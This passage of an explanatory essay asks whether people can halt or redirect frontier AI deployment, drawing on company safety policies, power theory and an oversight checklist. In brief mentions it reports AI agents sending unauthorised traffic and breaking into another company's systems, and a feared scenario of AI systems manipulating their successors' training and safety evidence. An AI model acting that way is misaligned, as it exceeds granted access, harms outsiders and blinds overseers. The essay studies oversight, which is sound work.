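# Can people stop or redirect AI deployment, or only regulate what follows?

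## The question and its three answers

Companies that build artificial intelligence decide many times a year whether to put a new system into use. These deployment decisions include public launches, but a company may also use a system internally, offer it to a few customers, or sell it to a hospital, which must then decide whether to use it. Governments, courts, employees and users all try to influence such decisions, some beforehand and some only once the system is running. People disagree about how much any of these groups can change.

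If some of the people who know a finished AI model best think it should not be released, can anyone stop the release? Staff at two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, were in roughly this position in November 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which relays a report by the news site Axios. Many employees doubted that the companies' unreleased models were fit for the public, and some feared that executives would put profit first. The argument had spread to whether future models should stay inside the companies, and whether training should continue at all. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company may hold back releases even when that is costly, and OpenAI's said new safety requirements could slow releases. Both were describing what a company might choose to do, which leaves open whether worried employees could stop a release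 themselves.

The dispute is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Halting a model means preventing or ending its deployment. Redirecting it is a milder step that means changing who may use it, for what, when, or with which safeguards, while keeping it in use. "Upstream" refers to everything up to and including the decision to deploy, and "downstream" refers to whatever people do afterwards about the effects.

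### Two senses of an automated deployment decision

"Automated deployment decision" can mean a human decision to deploy something automated, as when a board approves a chatbot or a bank's managers buy a system that scores loans. It can also mean a deployment decision that software prepares or makes, as when a program tests a new version of a system, records a pass and switches the new version on with nobody watching.

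People who ask whether AI can be stopped usually have a company's board in mind, but a board relies on reports that software may have produced. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, Anthropic says that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate the training and deployment of their successors, as well as the evidence about whether those successors are safe. Anthropic presents this as a plausible danger, not as something that has happened.

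Requiring a person to give final approval does not remove the difficulty. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe arrangements in which a person's only job is to approve a decision that a computer has already made. The approval is a rubber stamp if the reviewer would have given it no matter what the file contained. They also doubt that anyone can meaningfully supervise a language model in real time while it changes the code of a complex system, because even the developers of such systems often do not understand what a change will do. Tests can still catch some errors.

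### The stages at which a decision falls

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a public launch as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. In its account, earlier decisions, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, can make the launch inevitable. This is an argument about institutions that the paper does not measure, but it is a good reason to follow a model from the start and see who has the recognised right to decide at each point. Whether that person also has effective control is a separate question.

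**Training.** At this stage the model learns from data and the public cannot yet use it. The developer's leadership decides whether a training run starts, continues or pauses. Some developers have limited this choice with a safety framework, a written policy that links dangerous abilities to required safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment. One with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, whatever the company plans to do with it. The rule for Critical models therefore adds a check well before the release gate, the fixed point in a company's process that a system must pass before deployment. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic stopped work on some unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026.

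**Internal use.** Next, the company's own staff use the model, sometimes to build its successor. The leadership again makes the decision, and outsiders may never hear of the model. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) revealed an internal Anthropic model called "Model 2", apparently stronger than the company's best public line. Anthropic had no plan to release it. But a model that staff use every day is already deployed, so withholding it from the public does not halt deployment. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded in November that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The company has since announced a 14-day wait before any new advanced model may help to build the next one. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself recommended 60 to 90 days.

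**Release to selected customers.** The developer also chooses which outsiders get access first. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking ability worried the company, to more than 40 organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*, a commentary published that June, describes the choice of who gets access to frontier models as "a new form of power". It expresses unease about a private company holding that power but finds no obviously better arrangement, since a government that forces a company to sell to its competitors creates other problems.

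**General release** is what most people mean by deployment. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and may recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protection, but the company's leadership makes the final decision, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees, some influence over the evidence by authorising it to request external review of the company's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Governments can also intervene. In June 2026, the White House issued an order against Anthropic's models, which thezvi listed in *AI #173* under the heading "White House Pauses AI Deployment".

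A general release can leave out some of what a model can do. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly in September 2026 but initially limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers. This is a form of redirecting that a count of outright refusals would miss.

**Adoption by other organisations.** Once a model is on sale, each bank, hospital, insurer or ministry decides separately whether to use it, normally through its own management. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect most decisions affected by frontier AI to be made in such organisations, not in the laboratories. A hospital manager can turn a system down without having to persuade its developer, but other hospitals can still buy it.

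**Continued operation** is where it is hardest to find anyone making a decision. The organisation that runs a system has the right to switch it off, and so does the developer if the system runs on the developer's computers. But an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision, may keep running on a schedule long after the employee who set it up has changed jobs. In a 2026 survey for a vendor of control tools, 82 per cent of organisations had discovered unapproved agents running on their systems, while only a fifth had a set procedure for shutting old agents down. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who cite the survey, advise treating its figures as rough.

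**Withdrawal.** A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own machines by closing access. It can't withdraw an open-weight model this way. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves, and once the developer publishes them, anyone can download and run a copy. The developer can therefore stop such a model's deployment only before publishing it. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, turned out after release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. The model was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

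### Three answers

Some people think the power to stop AI deployment is real, and their best reason is that people have used it. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers raised concerns. The company's head of safety systems said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Two months later, Anthropic announced that it had put off the early training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models. It made the announcement eleven days after its stock-market debut, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays" (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic would not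 have accepted those delays if it had no choice about whether to proceed.

In both cases, though, the leadership wanted the halt or came to want it. The episodes are therefore good evidence that executives can stop their own models, but much weaker evidence that an engineer can stop one when the executives disagree.

Others think people don't really have the power to stop or redirect deployment, because competition, speed and dependence determine the outcome regardless of who formally makes the decision. Anthropic made this argument in a June 2026 post, writing that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). The company had already changed its own rules along these lines. Its original safety framework committed it to pausing development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In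 the 2026 versions, Anthropic does not commit to following its recommendations for the whole industry if other developers don't. It reasons that if one careful developer stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

A separate argument concerns speed: people may keep the right to stop a system but lose the ability, because the system changes before anyone has understood the last version. On dependence, Rosenbacke and colleagues point to governments that regulate the same companies they rely on for their own operations, and sometimes for investments and taxes.

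Anthropic has an obvious interest in an argument that excuses it from pausing alone, and it admits in the same policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Its later conduct also complicates the argument. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", yet he announced a delay to his own company's training in the same essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He considers a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about duration, since a lead of a few months allows a delay of six weeks, but it is hard to see how it could allow one of two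 years.

A middle position holds that people have real power, but only after AI is deployed, through liability, fines and rules of use. This appeals because a court doesn't have to predict anything and needs only a harm, a defendant and a law. Jensen Huang says that the civil and criminal liability of a laboratory whose model caused damage would be "incredible", according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Huang also dismisses the current fears as a distraction, and he has a commercial interest because his company, Nvidia, sells the chips that much of the industry runs on, but the point about liability doesn't depend on his motives.

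Manheim and Homewood define this position more precisely. They use "control" only for what people do before or during deployment to prevent a failure. They class liability and the right to appeal an automated decision as remedies, which belong to oversight. By their definitions, someone who says that people have power only over what follows deployment has given up control of the decision to deploy but kept a say over its consequences.

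The line between stopping deployment and regulating what follows is not always clear. A company that expects to pay damages may hold a model back before anyone has sued, so a rule about what follows deployment can also prevent it. Some harms also cannot be undone afterward. Fining the publisher of open weights, for example, does not recall the copies. Amodei evidently finds remedies insufficient, since he wants legislation that would slow development by blocking the training or deployment of models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. The June 2026 order also complicates the view that people can only regulate what follows, because a government acted on the deployment itself.

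### Whose power, and over what

"People" in this question may mean an engineer, a board, a state or the public, and the answer depends on which is meant. An engineer at OpenAI can raise a concern, and researchers' concerns preceded a halt in September 2026, but the company's written procedure gives the final decision to the leadership. The leadership can refuse to release its own model but has no say over a rival's. A state can bind the companies within its borders. Members of the public mostly encounter a model after its general release, when several stages have already passed without them. Rosenbacke and colleagues insist that the test for all of these people is whether they can stop the system, not just recommend a stop or publish their worries.

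It also matters whether people are trying to keep one model off the market or keep an ability out of the world. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, Axios reported that the company expected other developers to release models with similar powers in six to eighteen months. Less than five months later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. The two companies measure different things, so this does not establish that Astra had caught up with Mythos, but it suggests that one company's restraint may delay the spread of an ability only briefly. OpenAI also restricted the ability, at least at first, so people still had a choice about deployment after the rival model arrived.

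## What it means to have the power to stop something

Suppose an AI company gives its head of safety a written right to block any release. Over three years, the company launches a dozen models and she blocks none of them. She may have been powerless, the developers may have kept riskier plans from her because they knew she would object, or all twelve models may have been fine. The record would look the same in each case. How to interpret it depends on what counts as power, which political scientists have debated since the 1950s. They wrote mostly about senates and city halls, but their arguments also apply well to decisions about releasing AI models.

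### Four accounts of power

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. The drivers do so, but nobody would credit him with power over them, because they were going to keep right anyway. A policeman who sends the traffic down a side street does have power. On Dahl's definition, A has power over B to the extent that A "can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". A textbook from SLCC Pressbooks points out that the definition also covers preventing B from acting, as a veto does.

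Dahl turns the definition into a number. He takes the probability that B responds when A acts and subtracts the probability that B responds when A does nothing:

M = P(B responds | A acts) − P(B responds | A does not act)

Dahl's example is a student who has a 1 per cent chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 per cent chance if Dahl threatens to fail him. Dahl's power over the student's holiday reading is the difference, 0.98. The same calculation applies to the head of safety. If the company delays a worrying model 70 per cent of the time when she objects and 20 per cent of the time when she says nothing, her power over delays is 0.5. If the figure is 20 per cent either way, she has no power over delays, even if her contract says she does.

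Her veto is what Dahl calls the base of power, a resource that has no effect until she uses it. Threatening a veto counts as using it, so she can have power without ever blocking a release, as long as her threats change what the company does. If she neither blocks nor threatens, the formula can't be applied, because it requires an action by her.

Dahl also describes two ways an observer can misjudge who has power. In one, a company president announces policies and his top officials obey at once, but the head of sales suggested every policy. In the other, a senator guesses how the majority will vote and votes the same way, so his voting record makes him look like the most influential person in the chamber. Dahl calls this the problem of the chameleon. A head of safety who approves whatever the chief executive already favours would look influential for the same reason, without having any power.

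Dahl also doesn't think anyone can always say who has more power. He can get ten students to a Friday afternoon exam, and the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near his office from overstaying, but he sees no valid way to compare the two. It is just as hard to compare an engineer who can certainly delay one model with a regulator who can slightly slow twenty. It makes more sense to ask how much power one person has over one kind of decision at a time.

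All of this assumes that there is a decision to watch. Bachrach and Baratz (1963) argued in *Decisions and Nondecisions* that researchers who look only at decisions miss an important part of power, nondecision-making. People who practise it limit actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. A head of safety might hold a veto over public releases but never use it, because nobody asks her whether staff should start using a model internally or whether a worrying incident counts as minor, even though she would have said no to both.

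Someone may have arranged things that way, or the company's procedure may start too late. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises Bachrach and Baratz for failing to separate the first case, covert control by particular people, from the second, a bias in the institution as a whole. The distinction matters in practice because a company needs to find a manager who is hiding incidents, but if the procedure starts too late, honest managers will keep producing the same result.

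Bachrach and Baratz also have a stricter idea than Dahl of what a threat has to do. For them, power requires a conflict in which one side complies because it fears a penalty. They imagine a sentry who orders an unarmed man in uniform to halt. If the man stops because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the gun made no difference and the sentry exercised no power. If a saboteur runs on and the sentry shoots him, the sentry has used force but failed to get what he demanded. They describe President Truman's dismissal of General MacArthur in 1951 as an admission of defeat, since Truman had to remove a man he could not get to comply.

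By this reasoning, a veto works best when its holder never has to use it, so the fact that the head of safety has never blocked a release could be a sign of great power. For that to be true, developers must understand what she is demanding, see a blocked release as a loss, prefer doing what she asks to accepting that loss, and believe she would really block the release. Developers who believe her may also drop a plan because they expect her to refuse it, although that is hard to prove from outside.

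People stop believing in a power to stop something if it is never used. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse, used many of them and expressed concerns for years. It never used its strongest power, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. FINMA also said afterwards that its toolkit needed strengthening, so it is unclear whether the regulator was unwilling to act or poorly equipped to do so.

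The political theorist Steven Lukes added in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that the most effective way to control people may be to shape what they want, so that no conflict arises. Perhaps the head of safety has worked for years among people who believe that every delay gives the lead to a more reckless company, and she has come to believe it too. She never wants to say no, so nobody has to overrule her or hide anything from her.

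Lukes's account is by far the hardest to test. An observer who applies it has to claim that a person would want something different if the people around her had not influenced her. She can reply that she has heard their argument and finds it convincing, and she might be right. Economists mostly avoid this difficulty by taking people's preferences as given, so they can't detect this kind of power even where it exists.

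People can also see power where there is none. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) discusses the proposal that theorists need a separate concept of luck, for those who "get what they want without trying". When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 after its researchers had raised concerns, any researcher who wanted a halt got one. Those researchers had power only if their warnings changed the decision. If the leadership would have held the model back anyway, the researchers were lucky. The warnings came before the decision, but that doesn't show that they changed it.

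Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), thought that much of this debate confused power with its use. He defined power as an ability to bring something about, and people have abilities even when they are not using them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares abilities with dispositions such as fragility or solubility. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nothing has struck it. Parietti, in *On the Concept of Power*, calls power "the modal concept of politics", meaning that it concerns what could happen as well as what does.

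For Morriss, the head of safety has the power to stop a release if her refusal would actually stop it. Three years without a refusal are not evidence either way. This is the sense of power that fits a question about whether people *can* stop AI deployment. The older accounts remain useful because they describe how someone can appear to have an ability but lack it. The threat may change nothing, the question may never come up, or the person may no longer want to raise it.

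### What "can" means

If power is an ability, then on the traditional view someone has the power to do a thing when they would succeed if they tried. Philosophers call this view of ability the conditional analysis, and they developed it mainly for arguments about free will. Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace it from David Hume through G. E. Moore to A. J. Ayer. They explain that, on this analysis, "she could have done otherwise" means that she would have done otherwise if some condition had held, for instance if she had chosen to.

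Having someone press a stop button and seeing whether the system stops is an appealing but imperfect test of whether they have the power to stop it. The system may stop even though the person lacks that power, or keep running even though they have it.

J. L. Austin gave the example of a golfer who misses a short putt. The golfer may be right that he could have holed it, since he holes such putts nearly every time. One failure does not show that he lacked the ability. Likewise, a shutdown procedure that works on 99 nights out of 100 gives its operators a real ability to shut the system down, even if it fails tonight. Whether 99 in 100 is good enough depends on what happens when the procedure fails, which we can't learn by analyzing the word "can".

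In Keith Lehrer's counterexample to the conditional analysis, a man has a pathological horror of red sweets because they remind him of drops of blood. If he chose to take one from a bowl, he would succeed, because nothing is wrong with his arm. But he is incapable of choosing to, so it seems false that he can take one. The conditional analysis wrongly implies that he can, because it covers only what would happen if he tried, not whether he is able to try.

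Later versions have tried to fix this. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017), Vetter and Jaster examine the idea that an ability is a disposition to do something when trying to do it, and find that some of the old problems return. *Abilities and Success* (2019) proposes instead that, roughly, a person can do something if some action available to them would bring it about. This leaves open which actions count as available. Someone who does not know a safe's combination could turn the dial to the right numbers, and the safe would open, but few people would say that they can open it.

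Many people who are supposed to supervise software may be able to stop it but not know when they should. An operator may have a working switch, but if the monitoring screen shows nothing wrong, she has no reason to use it. Testing the switch won't reveal this problem. Philosophers also distinguish a general ability from a specific one. A pianist can play the piano in general but can't play it now if there is no piano in the room. Similarly, a company may know how to withdraw a model in general and still be unable to withdraw the copy that a customer is running this afternoon.

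### "Cannot" and "will not"

People who say that nobody can stop AI often mean that nobody will. The political philosopher David Estlund distinguishes what people can't do from what they won't do in the article *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011) and the book *Utopophobia* (2020). He writes about justice, and his opponents reject some of its demands as impossible because they think human beings are too selfish ever to meet them. Estlund replies that a person may be able to do something and still be extremely unlikely to do it. It is practically certain that he won't dance like a chicken in the middle of a lecture, for example, but he could easily do so.

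Estlund uses a version of the conditional analysis, on which a person is able to do something if they would tend to succeed when they tried and didn't give up. The word "tend" allows for Austin's golfer, who can miss a putt he is able to make. Lehrer's example of the sweets is harder for Estlund to handle, because some people really can't bring themselves to do something. But he does not accept "I can't bring myself to" as a general excuse. A man who says he can't bring himself to be less selfish has described his character without showing that anything prevents him.

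The difference between being unable to stop a system and being unwilling to stop it matters to anyone who wants to change the outcome. It doesn't matter for forecasting the next release, because the model gets released either way. If a company cannot stop a system, it needs a better off switch, better information, or more time. If it can but will not, its incentives or leadership have to change, and a better switch would be a waste of money. The difference also matters for blame. Amodei's remark that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" includes a claim of each kind, and the second would explain why development continues even if the first were false.

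The distinction between being unable and being unwilling to stop a release also depends on whose ability is in question. An engineer may be unable to stop a release solely because her managers have decided to go ahead. In that case, the company is able to stop it even though she is not.

A group can often do what none of its members can do alone. Four people can carry a piano, for example, and a parliament can pass a law. It is harder to say what a group can do when every member could do their part but none will unless the others do. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the leading AI companies this way, since each can slow its own work but none can slow the others. The industry would slow down if they all did, but that leaves open whether the industry has the power to slow down.

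Estlund gives an example with the same structure. A patient needs an operation that takes two surgeons, Slice to cut and Patch to stitch, but both prefer to go golfing. Slice can say that cutting would be worse than useless, since Patch will not be there to stitch, and Patch can say that there is no wound for him to close. Each is right about what he should do given the other's absence, and the patient dies of something the two could easily have treated. It would be odd to call the operation impossible, but it is also hard to identify one person who failed to perform it.

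The conditional analysis is unhelpful here because it depends on what would happen if the group tried, and it is unclear what it means for a group to try. A board tries to do something by voting, and its officers then carry out the vote, but a set of rival companies has no vote to take. "They could stop if they all tried" may be true of the rivals, but no one is in a position to make that choice. A group has the power to stop something, in the relevant sense, when it has some way of reaching a decision and its members will act on the result. Rivals could acquire that power by making an agreement they can enforce, but until they do, each can decide only its own conduct.

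The rule a group uses to make decisions can matter as much as who belongs to it. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that before a rocket launch, the controllers ask every station in turn, and one "no-go" holds the launch. If every station had to agree to a hold, the same people with the same knowledge would stop far fewer launches.

### Losing control without losing the right to decide

So far, the head of safety has understood what she is looking at. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) show what happens when that knowledge is hard to acquire. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over what gets decided. They argue that real authority tends to follow information, so the person with the right to decide can lose control of a decision while fully retaining that right.

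The model has two people, a principal and a subordinate. The original calls the subordinate the agent, which would be confusing here because of AI agents. Examples of such pairs include a board and its managers, or a chief executive and the head of a division. At an AI company, the principal could be the leadership and the subordinate the team that proposes a release.

A principal and a subordinate have at least three possible projects, which neither can tell apart at first. The principal's favourite is worth B to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth b to him. Doing nothing is worth zero to both, and each would rather do nothing than choose blindly, because at least one project would be very bad for them. Their interests partly overlap, so if the subordinate's favourite goes ahead, the principal gets a fraction α of B on average, and if hers goes ahead, he gets a fraction β of b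 on average.

Both then investigate. The principal puts in enough effort to learn all the payoffs with probability E, at a cost g(E), and the subordinate learns them with probability e, at a cost g(e). If the principal learns the payoffs, she picks her own favourite, whatever he recommends. If she does not but he does, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, since it is worth something to her on average and she would do worse by guessing. If neither learns anything, nothing goes ahead. That gives the two payoffs:

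Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

Subordinate: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

In the first line, EB is what she gets from cases where she knows enough to choose. The middle term covers cases where she is uninformed (1 − E) and he is informed (e), so she rubber-stamps. The last term is the disutility of her effort. His line works the same way.

Each chooses the effort that maximises their own payoff, given the other's effort. If B and b are both 0.5, α is 0.8, and the costs are E²/2 and e²/2, the principal's best effort is E = (1 − αe)B = 0.5 − 0.4e. She checks less when she expects him to have done the work or when she trusts his taste. The subordinate's best effort is e = (1 − E)b = 0.5 − 0.5E, so he works less when he expects her to overrule him. β drops out because he gets βb when she overrules him, whether or not he did any work. Solving the two equations gives E = 0.375 and e = 0.3125.

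Now suppose that checking becomes four times as hard for the principal, perhaps because the projects are more complicated or because she has four times as many to check. Her best effort becomes E = 0.125 − 0.1e, while his equation stays the same.

| | Original cost of checking | Four times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Principal learns the payoffs (E) | 0.375 | 0.079 |
| Subordinate learns the payoffs (e) | 0.3125 | 0.461 |
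| Principal makes the choice | 37.5% of cases | 7.9% |
| Subordinate's proposal goes through | 19.5% | 42.4% |
| Nothing goes ahead | 43.0% | 49.7% |
| Principal's payoff | 0.195 | 0.197 |

The principal has the same right to overrule as before, but the subordinate now decides about 42 per cent of all cases, up from about 20. Among the projects that go ahead, the share he decides rises from roughly a third to more than four fifths.

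In the last row, the principal is no worse off even though she has lost most of her control. She saves effort on checking and her subordinate works harder, and in this example the two gains slightly outweigh what she loses by approving projects that she would not have picked. This result depends on α being high. If the subordinate's favourite were worth only a fifth as much to her as her own (α = 0.2), the same increase in the effort checking takes would cut her payoff by about half, from 0.139 to 0.070. Overload therefore harms a board much more when its staff want something very different from what it wants.

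A busy principal may also get less information from her subordinate. Aghion and Tirole consider whether a subordinate would volunteer information that makes the principal's checking easier, and find that he gains from her being slightly better informed only if β is greater than e. If β is 0.4, the subordinate in the example would want to help her at the original cost of checking, where e is 0.3125, but would rather she didn't know at the higher cost, where e is 0.461.

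Besides overload, they list other conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including urgency and having several superiors who must all agree before intervening. They observe that outside thesis examiners who get involved only when the finished text arrives usually have to accept it, as do company directors who wait for the annual report.

How far the model applies to AI releases depends on its assumption that a project the principal knows nothing about, if her subordinate recommends it, is on average better for her than no project. That is why she says yes when she is uninformed. The assumption may be false for an AI model that might help people build weapons. Aghion and Tirole discuss a similar case in a footnote. If one of the subordinate's possible projects would do the principal real damage, and he can prove which one it is, she can refuse to approve anything until he has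 ruled it out. She then keeps some control without investigating herself. Company rules that forbid deployment until the developers have shown that safeguards work follow the same logic. But this only works if she can verify the proof, and Anthropic worries that AI systems might one day undermine such verification by manipulating the evidence about their successors.

In another version, the subordinate goes ahead without asking, and the principal can stop the project later, but only at some loss to herself. She then steps in only when letting the project continue would hurt her more than stopping it. The subordinate therefore gets his way even when the project is bad for her, as long as stopping it would be worse, and the more a late stop would hurt her, the more such cases there are.

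### Control, and a checklist for it

Rosenbacke and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the practice of auditors, referees and bank supervisors. By their definition, control exists when people or bodies that an outsider could name are really able to notice that something is seriously wrong, contest the decision, and block, halt or limit the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". The definition also requires that these people answer for failing to act when they should.

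Rosenbacke and colleagues separate technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people are in a position to decide to do so. For example, Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct in September 2026 that forbids its models from ever resisting correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this the right rule for the machine, but it leaves open who is able to shut a model down and who decides to do it. In their account, institutional control requires information, authority, independence and time. Anyone who supposedly has the power to stop a deployment needs these four things as well as the technical means.

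- Information: does this person find out about the problem, and can they understand and verify what they are told? In May 2026 engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents that the company was testing. They did not grasp what it meant until an audit in July, by which time the agents had broken into another company's systems. The engineers had data in May, but they did not yet have information in the sense that a decision needs.

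- Authority: can they stop the deployment themselves, or only advise someone else to? This includes whether the matter comes to them at all, since a veto over public release gives no authority over a model that never leaves the building. For a board or a committee, it also includes how many members have to agree.

- Independence: can they say no without losing their job, their budget or their access, and can the company survive their saying it? NASA has a separate team check any software whose failure could endanger astronauts, and gives that team its own managers and its own money, on the view that one kind of independence is not enough. Pressure from rival companies belongs under this heading too.

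- Time: does the information arrive, and can they act on it, before the outcome is fixed? For a step that nobody can reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, only the time before the step counts.

- Technical means: if they give the order, does the system actually stop, in every place where it is running?

A person needs all five, and strength in one does not make up for the lack of another. The head of safety's contract gives her authority over releases through a written veto, but it doesn't show whether she has the other four.

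The definition includes accountability, but the list of five conditions does not, because those conditions determine only whether someone can stop a deployment. Accountability affects whether they will, since the prospect of having to answer for a bad decision gives them a reason to act. A regulator or a board could meet all five conditions and still let a dangerous system through because objecting was unpleasant and nobody would ever ask why it had kept quiet.

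## Stopping a release inside the company that built the model

The head of safety in the earlier example had a written veto, which is rare at the leading AI companies. These companies follow similar steps before a launch. Staff test the model, compare the results with a written threshold and make a recommendation. Executives then decide, and a board may review the decision. Anthropic describes its process in the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI in the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in the Frontier Safety Framework. Each company wrote its own document and can change it.

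### From the first test to the executives' decision

The company usually tests its own model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company's specialists assess the dangers and draft a Risk Report. They can't block a release, but they choose what to look for and how hard to try to draw it out of the model, and everyone later in the process depends on what they find. In 2024 Anthropic decided against having its board approve the tests in advance, because its most accurate tests kept changing. It also extended a deadline that, by its own account, it had just missed by three days, lengthening the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. Its reason, that hurried tests are worse, is sensible.

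Staff then compare the results with a threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Some thresholds leave a lot of room for judgement. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate, making two years' progress in one, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain, so a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (nine times nine). In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that it was finding an earlier version of this threshold harder to rule out, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

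METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did not fully agree with Anthropic's judgement. It spent eleven weeks studying the company's research and estimated that its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, which extends well below and well above double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold".

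METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative, so readers can check only part of their reasoning. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

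On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the amended share prospectus, in which the company bases this judgement on "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both judgements can be correct, since one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading. Neither judgement stopped a model. Under the policy, when a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic must commission outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers it, and some planned security and monitoring measures follow, but halting the model would take a separate decision.

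Safety staff can push for that decision. In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was close to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing out their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He delayed the launch anyway, a decision he called painful, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. After almost a week of further tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

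The safety team had some power over the release date by Dahl's measure, assuming Amodei would not have ordered the extra tests without their warning. The case shows less about their power over whether the model was released, because their worry went away and nobody found out what Amodei would have done if they had kept objecting.

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive receives staff feedback together with the Risk Report. Employees can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and to someone other than the officer who runs the policy. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. But that channel only covers breaches, so an employee who thinks a release is reckless but permitted can only give feedback.

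The decision then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Together they make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to deploy or develop models. The policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between them. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the chief executive or a delegate can accept or reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework gives the decision to an internal governance body rather than a named officer. When a model reaches what the company calls a critical capability level, that body has to accept the safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough, before general release.

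Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear of the decision after the executives have made it. Outside reviewers get the Risk Report within a week of the board receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. All of them are in much the same position as Aghion and Tirole's outside examiners, who see the thesis when it is finished. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model. If it concludes that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than its predecessors, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and its staff may have been using the model for some time by then. At least some models get an earlier check, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on a review before internal deployment.

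### What a rival's behaviour can change

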